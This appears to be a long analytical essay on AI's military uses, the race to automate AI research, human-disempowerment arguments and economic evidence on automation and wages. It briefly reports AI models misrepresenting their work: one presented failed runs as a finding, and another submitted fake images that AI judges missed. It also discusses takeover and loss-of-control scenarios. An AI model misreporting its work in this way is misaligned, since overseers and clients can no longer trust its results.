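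On 4 March, less than a week into the war, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the designation bars the department and its contractors from using the company's products in their operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority took seriously Hegseth's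 warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the three judges, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at a hearing in May.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

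The dispute shows that a government can make it very expensive for a supplier to limit how its AI is used. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other AI companies will have noticed. The Pentagon was demanding the right to decide for itself how to use Claude, which doesn't show that it was about to field weapons that ran on Claude without human approval. Anthropic's limit on weapons may also be temporary, because the company says AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that objection weakens as AI improves. Its objection to domestic surveillance rests on people's rights, so better AI wouldn't remove it.

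### The race to automate AI research

Governments and companies also compete to automate the research that produces better AI. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain why a lead in this work could be decisive. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI designs the next.

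If one country reaches this tenfold speed six months before its rival, it makes five years of progress at the old pace in that time while the rival makes half a year, so it is 4.5 years ahead. If the rival then reaches the same speed, the gap stays at 4.5 years of progress, which the rival can cover in about five months. The lead keeps growing only if better AI continues to speed up the research, in which case the rival may never catch up.

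Faster progress creates pressure to remove people from decisions. If progress is ten times faster, a one-month pause for human review gives up ten months of progress at the old speed. Some companies still accept such delays, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

AI already does much of the programming. Anthropic says Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, but that doesn't mean AI does 90% of the research. The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). People would still have to choose the questions and interpret the results, and experiments would still need time on scarce chips. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise distinguish fully autonomous recursion from research in which AI assists people.

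Hendrycks and colleagues also think states might knowingly accept a large risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who feared losing an AI race might tolerate a risk of more than 10%. But a state that feared a rival's lead could sabotage the rival's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such an attack, which would be greatest for the most aggressive plans, to deter states from openly trying to dominate.

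### Why leaders might keep command

Commanders give up their own authority if they automate strategy, but not if they automate their analysts' work. Albergotti found no indication that the military or Palantir wanted to take people out of the kill chain altogether, but people familiar with Palantir's plans told him that language models might one day make targeting decisions by themselves.

According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may do much better. Ukrainian drone makers have as much reason as anyone to want speed, but they told Air Force Times that they leave the final decision to strike to a person because the risk of hitting civilians is too high.

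Mistakes matter more when they can start or widen a war. If an automated defence handled 1,000 alerts a day and wrongly responded to one in 100,000 with an attack, it would make an unprovoked attack about every 100 days. If the other side's system responded as fast, nobody would have time to explain that the first attack was an error. People also make such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Waiting for a person to decide helps only if that person has the time and information to notice that something is wrong.

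Governments have gone furthest in keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspectors check compliance with these declarations, which also don't prevent AI from analysing the warnings on which a president would have to act within minutes. A Senate defence bill would go further and forbid the American military to let AI decide on nuclear use, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

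The rules for other weapons are looser. A 2023 directive from the U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. That sentence sets no specific level, and the directive exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, which might include software that only recommends targets. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a rapid update of the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he worried about changes that would speed up the use of autonomous weapons, shorten testing or limit human judgement.

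### Whether superintelligence would give power to its owner

In *Control Inversion*, which the newsletter Import AI summarises, Aguirre argues that increasingly capable AI systems will absorb power from people rather than grant it to them. States race to build these systems because they expect the winner to become more powerful. If Aguirre is right, a leader who won the race would lose control to the system instead of to a foreign rival.

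The speed argument helps explain how this could happen even with an obedient system. During a one-hour meeting, an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person does 100 hours of work, or two and a half working weeks. The leader can make it wait for instructions and lose most of the advantage it was built to provide, or let it act and find out afterwards what it did. A leader with a rival close behind will be tempted to let it act. Over time, the leader would approve results without understanding the choices that led to them.

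In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, which predates Aguirre's paper, Bales argues that more work would be needed to show that radical human disempowerment is likely. One gap in the argument is that people can lose control over details but keep power over outcomes. A president who can't follow a system's reasoning might still tell it to defend a border and leave the neighbours alone, and get exactly that. Such a president would control less of the process than any predecessor but could achieve more. This reply depends on the system being obedient and on the president having some way to check that it is, perhaps by using other AI systems.

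*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers a reply for systems that don't obey people. It uses biology and game theory to argue that several powerful agents often settle into arrangements in which none destroys or subjugates the others. This is somewhat reassuring if people keep enough power to be worth bargaining with, but Aguirre worries that they wouldn't.

Aguirre's argument can affect the race even if leaders aren't certain he is right. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut their precautions because they prefer their own success to a rival's. If leaders believed the AI would end up in charge whoever built it, they would have much less reason to finish first.

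## Economic reasons why people might keep their work

Machines have been taking over human tasks for more than two centuries, but most people in rich countries still have jobs. Economists' explanations for this are the strongest case against the Advantage premise. Most of these explanations assume that machines leave something for people to do, so they are much weaker if AI can do everything.

### New tasks

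In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans explains Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of two opposite effects of technology on work. It moves existing tasks from workers to machines, but it also creates new tasks that people do better. Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* gives the example of factories that reorganised around electric motors and needed people to run and maintain new machine tools, check quality and plan production.

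David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. That change took 78 years, so the share of workers in older kinds of jobs fell by only about 1.2% a year. If AI took over 60% of work in 20 years, new work would have to appear about four times as fast as it did over that period to make up for the loss.

A new job may also consist mostly of old tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the example of prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI. It involves deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. A system that could already do each of these tasks could do the new job as soon as the job existed.

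In *Not All Is Well with AI*, Acemoglu (2026) replies that human and machine intelligence are so different that they are more likely to complement each other than to compete. People learn from a few examples and from each other, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 weaken this argument, although a system that proves theorems may still be slow to learn an unfamiliar job. Acemoglu doesn't expect markets to produce enough new tasks on their own. In his account, British workers' wages stagnated or fell in the early Industrial Revolution, then rose from the 1830s because of political reform, organised labour and a change in the direction of technology.

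New tasks can delay the replacement of human workers for as long as people learn them faster or more cheaply than AI does. They can't prevent full automation, because AI that can do all valuable work can do the new work too.

### Jobs in which the remaining tasks gain value

In the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of production, one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better.

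Suppose a worker divides the day equally between two tasks. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities, so the worker produces ½ × ½, or 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality of ½, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and output doubles to 0.5. Output would stay at 0.25 if the machine's quality were only 0.25, half the worker's original quality at that task.

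If another machine can do the remaining task at a quality of 0.9, the firm would produce 0.45 without the worker, so the worker adds only 0.05. Before that machine existed, the firm would have produced nothing without the worker. Gans accepts that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once a firm has a credible way to automate the whole job.

Radiologists show how a job can survive partial automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains this by noting that they do much more than read scans. He argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay, while automating all of them lowers it, as he expects for Uber drivers.

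The effect of automation on pay also depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, find that when automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, pay tends to rise because fewer people can do what is left. When it removes the hardest tasks, as the imagined Aviation Maintenance Automator would for aircraft mechanics, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall.

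Pay can rise for the workers who remain even if their number falls. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Employment then stays level only if demand grows to match or workers spend more time on each case, as with the claims handler whose checks software took over. O-ring effects therefore keep some work human and raise some workers' pay, but only while a machine can't do the remaining task well enough.

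### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones thinks the same mechanism limits what AI can do for an entire economy. He calls the tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would raise output only modestly before firms ran short of something else.

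How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. When it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other, like a lorry and its driver. When it is above 1, firms can replace much of one input with more of the other.

A simple model with one unit of human labour, *A* units of AI and equal weights on the two shows the difference that the elasticity of substitution between them makes. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2/(1/*A* + 1). At an elasticity of 2, it is (½√*A* + ½)². The wage is the value of what one more unit of labour would add.

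| AI input | Output (elasticity 0.5) | Labour's share | Wage | Output (elasticity 2) | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 | 4.33 | 24% | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |

At the lower elasticity, a hundred times as much AI nearly doubles output, and no amount could more than double it. Nearly all income goes to labour because AI becomes so plentiful compared with people. At the higher elasticity, labour's share falls to 9%, but the wage still rises more than fivefold because output grows about thirtyfold. Wages rise in both cases because people still supply something that AI doesn't.

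*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives some evidence that the elasticity of substitution is low. Estimates for capital and labour are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and these are probably too high for individual tasks. The history of computing also suggests a low elasticity, because computing became cheaper faster than firms found uses for it. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%.

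The forecasts are very sensitive to this elasticity. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. With unlimited AI, the model above gives the same 19% rise at an elasticity of 0.2, but output doubles at 0.5. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI that can do most of what an office worker does.

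Machines have also removed weak links in the past. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

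Weak links delay full automation, but they also raise wages, which gives companies a reason to automate the remaining tasks. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that full automation could come sooner if companies direct their research at those tasks. In the worked example, with 100 units of AI and an elasticity of 0.5, a worker earns 1.96 while a unit of AI earns about 0.0002. A firm would therefore profit from any system that did the worker's task using fewer than 10,000 units of AI.

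### The ceiling that computing puts on wages

Suppose AI in the same example learns to do the human task, and one unit of AI does as much of it as one worker. The 100 units of AI and the worker are then interchangeable, so the economy has 101 units to divide equally between the two tasks. Output rises from 1.98 to 50.5, but the wage falls from 1.96 to 0.5 and labour's share from 99% to 1%.

An employer will now pay a worker no more than *k* × *p*, where *k* is the number of units of computing needed to do the same work and *p* is what each unit could earn elsewhere. When the computing costs $10 an hour, a worker who asks for $15 loses the job. If the human task in the example were hard enough to take ten units of AI, the wage would settle at about 1.15 and stay there however much AI the economy had.

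Restrepo (2025) proves a general version of this result in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work with enough computing, and that computing keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because it is not valuable enough to justify the computing it would take.

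Wages stay positive in this model, but labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo's title refers to the model's implication that the economy would barely change if half of all people stopped working. He lists decision-making and national security among the likely bottlenecks, and judicial work as supplementary. If he is right about decision-making and national security, the economic reasons to keep human decision-makers are weaker than those to keep human potters or hotel staff.

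Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that this protects today's workers, who already benefit from partial automation. The worked example supports their doubt. A person with no AI who divided the day between the two tasks would produce 0.5, which equals the wage after full automation but is only about a quarter of the 1.96 the worker earned when AI did one task.

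Restrepo's extension to science gives a more hopeful result. If AI also does research, better technology makes every unit of computing more productive, so the wages tied to computing rise, though they still grow more slowly than the economy.

Korinek and Suh study how wages might reach this ceiling. In their model, some tasks take more computing than others, and the outcome depends on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever as long as there are enough of these tasks. If there is a maximum, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse. This takes 20 years in one of their AGI scenarios and five in the other. In another scenario, AI rapidly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then recover once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

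Wages can collapse suddenly. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have fallen by about 85%. Rising wages at 80% automation would therefore be a poor guide to wages at 90%.

### When comparative advantage protects wages

People might keep some work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose an hour of AI can produce $1,000 worth of chip designs or $100 worth of bookkeeping, and a person can produce $30 worth of bookkeeping in an hour. Replacing an hour of the person's work would take 18 minutes of AI time, which could instead produce $300 worth of chip designs, so the person keeps the job and earns up to $30 an hour.

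The bookkeeper's job is protected because an hour of AI time can earn $1,000 elsewhere, which makes it too valuable to spend on bookkeeping. If companies build so many data centres that another hour of AI time earns only $20 in its best remaining use, the 18 minutes AI needs to do an hour of the bookkeeper's work will cost $6. The bookkeeper's pay then can't stay above $6 an hour.

Noahpinion argues that people will keep well-paid jobs as long as something specific to AI stays scarce, such as computing power or the energy that governments allow it to use. This argument is correct if the supply is fixed, but Restrepo shows why it may fail if the supply keeps growing. If AI did everything except farming, food would become increasingly scarce relative to everything else, and its price would rise until AI was worth using on farms too. In his model, the value of computing never falls to zero,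 so comparative advantage keeps wages above zero but doesn't reserve any essential task for people.

By Restrepo's figures, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and all the world's computers together can do about 10²¹. Total computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains. But AI may need far fewer calculations than a brain for many tasks. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain uses the equivalent of billions.

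Physical tasks may need much more computing power to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines. It shows that people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time, and indefinitely if computing power stopped growing. Thompson and colleagues warn that computing power may become harder to expand because chips are improving more slowly. They also cite a study which found that, for computer-vision tasks that were already technically possible to automate, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

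Their other example is now out of date. In October 2025 they used ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, to show how much computing power some abilities might need, since the best AI score at the time was 16%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

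Comparative advantage also gives little protection if machines outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Suppose a person can earn $30 a day and needs $20 for food and housing. If data centres and automated factories bid up the price of land and electricity until those cost $40, the person could still find work but couldn't live on the pay. Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources can hold back growth and make wages collapse. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee about wages fails when AI competes for such resources, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. He adds that wages and income from land would still rise in total, which would help landowners more than tenants.

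Comparative advantage doesn't prevent any particular job from being automated, and may not delay it. It leaves people some work at some wage, but that wage is high only while computing power is scarce relative to its valuable uses.

### Work that customers want a person to do

The ceiling on wages doesn't apply if customers are paying specifically for a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues use the example of athletes. People watch sport for human struggle and achievement, which no amount of computing can supply, even though a robot could run faster than any sprinter.

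Restrepo thinks the preference for human workers applies to less work than people expect. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system imitated the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. He also doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. These examples are persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less so where they value another person's attention or effort.

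Even modest demand of this kind could support wages. Labour has received about 65% of American business income since 1950. If the economy became 100 times as large and people spent 10% of their income on services that only people could provide, total wages would be about 15 times as high. This requires spending on human services to grow as fast as the rest of the economy. If people wanted only a fixed number of concerts and haircuts, and AI offered good alternatives whenever the price rose, labour's share would fall towards zero.

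The same could apply to jobs that a society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". In their model, labour remains scarcer than capital if the share of tasks reserved for people is larger than labour's share of all productive resources. That would take just over 9% of tasks if there were ten times as much capital as labour, and about 1% if there were 100 times as much. This assumes that the economy needs those tasks and that workers can move into them, which may be difficult. Most accountants, for example, could not become professional athletes.

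Demand for human service is the only one of these economic reasons that would prevent full automation however good AI became. It would protect only a limited set of jobs, and those workers would depend on spending by people who own machines or receive a share of the income from those machines. Reserving the work of judges and lawmakers for people would also leave some important decisions to humans.

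### Liability and licences

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, contrary to Restrepo's conclusion, that people will still be needed to set goals, check results and accept liability when an AI system makes a costly mistake. It describes the cost of human checking as the main limit on growth and predicts that this cost will matter more as AI does more.

Liability requires someone who can pay, but that doesn't have to be the person who does the work. An insurer could accept responsibility for an AI system's mistakes and charge a premium, just as it insures factories. If the system made fewer mistakes than a human professional, the premium could also be lower. Liability is most likely to keep people at work where nobody can yet estimate how often AI fails, or where a possible loss is too large for any company to cover.

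Licensing laws can forbid anyone but a qualified person to do a task, whatever the cost. A law that required a doctor to examine every patient would block automation of that task while the law was in force. But many rules could be satisfied with a signature. If AI drew up building plans and a licensed engineer only had to check and sign them, the rule would keep a person formally in charge while most of the jobs disappeared.

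Both barriers mostly delay automation or keep a small part of each job human. Licences can do more, but only if lawmakers keep them as unlicensed AI gets cheaper and better.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies need time to build useful products and organisations need time to change how they work. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and controlling AI. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil calls thinkers with this view "the patient" because they expect AI both to displace and to complement workers gradually.

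Electricity is a good precedent for the delay. Thomas Edison built power stations in 1881, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. As Noahpinion explains, owners at first just replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved them little. The gains came in the 1920s, after they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged factories around the flow of production.

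AI could spread faster than motors did in factories because some of it requires less reorganisation. A factory had to install motors and move its machines, but an AI agent that can use email and ordinary software can take over a remote worker's tasks within the existing process. Coey suggests that economists should model such systems as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. New companies can also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older companies that adapt slowly.

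Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about speed, so it could be right about the next two decades even if AI eventually did nearly all work. The delay would matter a great deal to workers. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are spread evenly, about 2.5% of a workforce retires each year. A change that took 40 years could therefore happen entirely through retirement. If it took five years, only about one in eight of the workers being replaced would retire in that time, and employers would have to move or dismiss the rest.

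## What the evidence on jobs and AI use shows so far

If AI is replacing people, the signs would be users handing over whole tasks more often and checking less of the result, employers hiring fewer people for the work AI can do, and few new kinds of work appearing. If AI mostly augments workers, users would keep working through tasks with it, hiring in jobs exposed to AI would hold steady or grow, and new work would appear around the technology.

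These predictions don't separate the two cases cleanly. A programmer who delegates more to an agent may use the time to take on more projects, and hiring can fall because borrowing has become expensive. Employers may also be keeping their staff only because AI isn't good enough yet to replace them.

### The length of tasks that agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt many tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the time a task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

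METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

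In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, in less than two years agents would reach tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours.

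The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error is a real possibility for the new tasks, because most of their human times are estimates, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

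A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

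METR itself gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the project, and an employee who already knows the project would be faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve working with other people and have goals that no program can score.

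For the November update, METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work on evaluation design "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

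Training probably explains much of this difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as it can with code and mathematics. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in those fields.

### Office work and freelance projects

Epoch AI also built a test from its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models' output by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

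GPT-6 Astra's mistakes on a pilot experiment show why a missed requirement can matter. It set the length limit on the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which a careless reader might have published.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models the following month, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. These results are hard to reconcile with the "professional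 outputs that match industry standards" advertised in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A model can score 82% on individual requirements and still fail every task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 14% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each one. Modest improvements near the top of the scale could therefore suddenly turn many failed tasks into acceptable ones. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

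The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

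The best rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that by July 2026 rates had reached 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. American export controls interrupted the Fable 5 test after 218 projects, but its rate would still be 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. Part of its lead came from a larger budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others.

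The budget allows a rough comparison with the cost of freelancers. The projects were worth just over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. An agent that spends $150 per attempt and succeeds 16.1% of the time costs about $930 for each acceptable result, so on average a client would do better to hire the freelancer. At a success rate of 25% the costs would be equal, leaving out the client's time spent sorting good work from bad. (The $150 was a ceiling, so the actual cost may have been lower.)

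Automating the sorting doesn't work yet. AI judges tested on the index overstated GPT-5.5's rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the file and inspecting the shape.

AI scores much higher on GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025. It contains tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026.

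In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by each industry's share of the economy, as GDPval does. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, such as chip design and finance, and they built a competing test around those. Their stated reason, that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, bears on the Advantage premise.

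### Why the test results differ

These tests cover different work and count success differently.

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly software tasks with clear instructions | An automatic check | Half of tasks up to 27 hours long (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Single pieces of office work with a full brief | Being at least as good as one expert's version | 83% of comparisons (March 2026) |
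| Epoch AI | Its employees' regular tasks | Meeting the whole employee standard | No task passed (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | A client would accept the result | 16.1% of projects (July 2026) |

A GDPval judge can prefer the AI's report even if an employer would have to correct it, because the human expert's version has faults too. Epoch's graders applied a fixed standard, so a report could be better than another and still fail. GDPval tasks also came with complete briefs, and preparing the brief is part of the work in an ordinary job. Project length matters less than METR's results might suggest, since the Remote Labor Index found that longer projects weren't reliably harder for AI across its many fields.

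The length of the tasks AI can complete also depends heavily on how often it has to succeed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI had itself reported that its models do worse on employees' real requests than on the tasks in METR's original set.

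This is probably the best evidence that software benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, but the gap may be smaller than Naam's figures imply. He extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's measurements directly. He also discusses the objection that some requests may be impossible. If one in ten were, AI would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and a human colleague would also score lower on this measure than on METR's tasks.

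For now, the Capability premise holds for a growing range of work with clear instructions and checkable results, but not for most complete projects. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) generously calls the newest models "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

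### How people divide work with AI

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closest to measuring automation and augmentation directly. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, and as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude by asking questions, revising and checking. At the beginning of 2025, about 41% of consumer conversations were automation and 55% were augmentation. By August, automation was slightly more common, at 49% to 47%. In November, augmentation was more common again, at 52% to 45%.

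Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate far more than chatbot users do. In August 2025, 77% of their use was automated. Part of this difference arises because collaboration is unlikely when a program sends Claude a thousand invoices and no person is there to discuss them. But an employer replacing workers would also use Claude this way, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to write a birthday speech isn't replacing anyone's job.

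OpenAI's researchers sorted ChatGPT conversations differently in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and the rest were self-expression. Among messages about work, 56% asked for a finished product. Over the previous year, however, requests for information or advice had grown faster than requests to produce something. Neither company's consumer data shows the steady shift to delegation that the replacement hypothesis predicts, although both datasets predate the agents of 2026.

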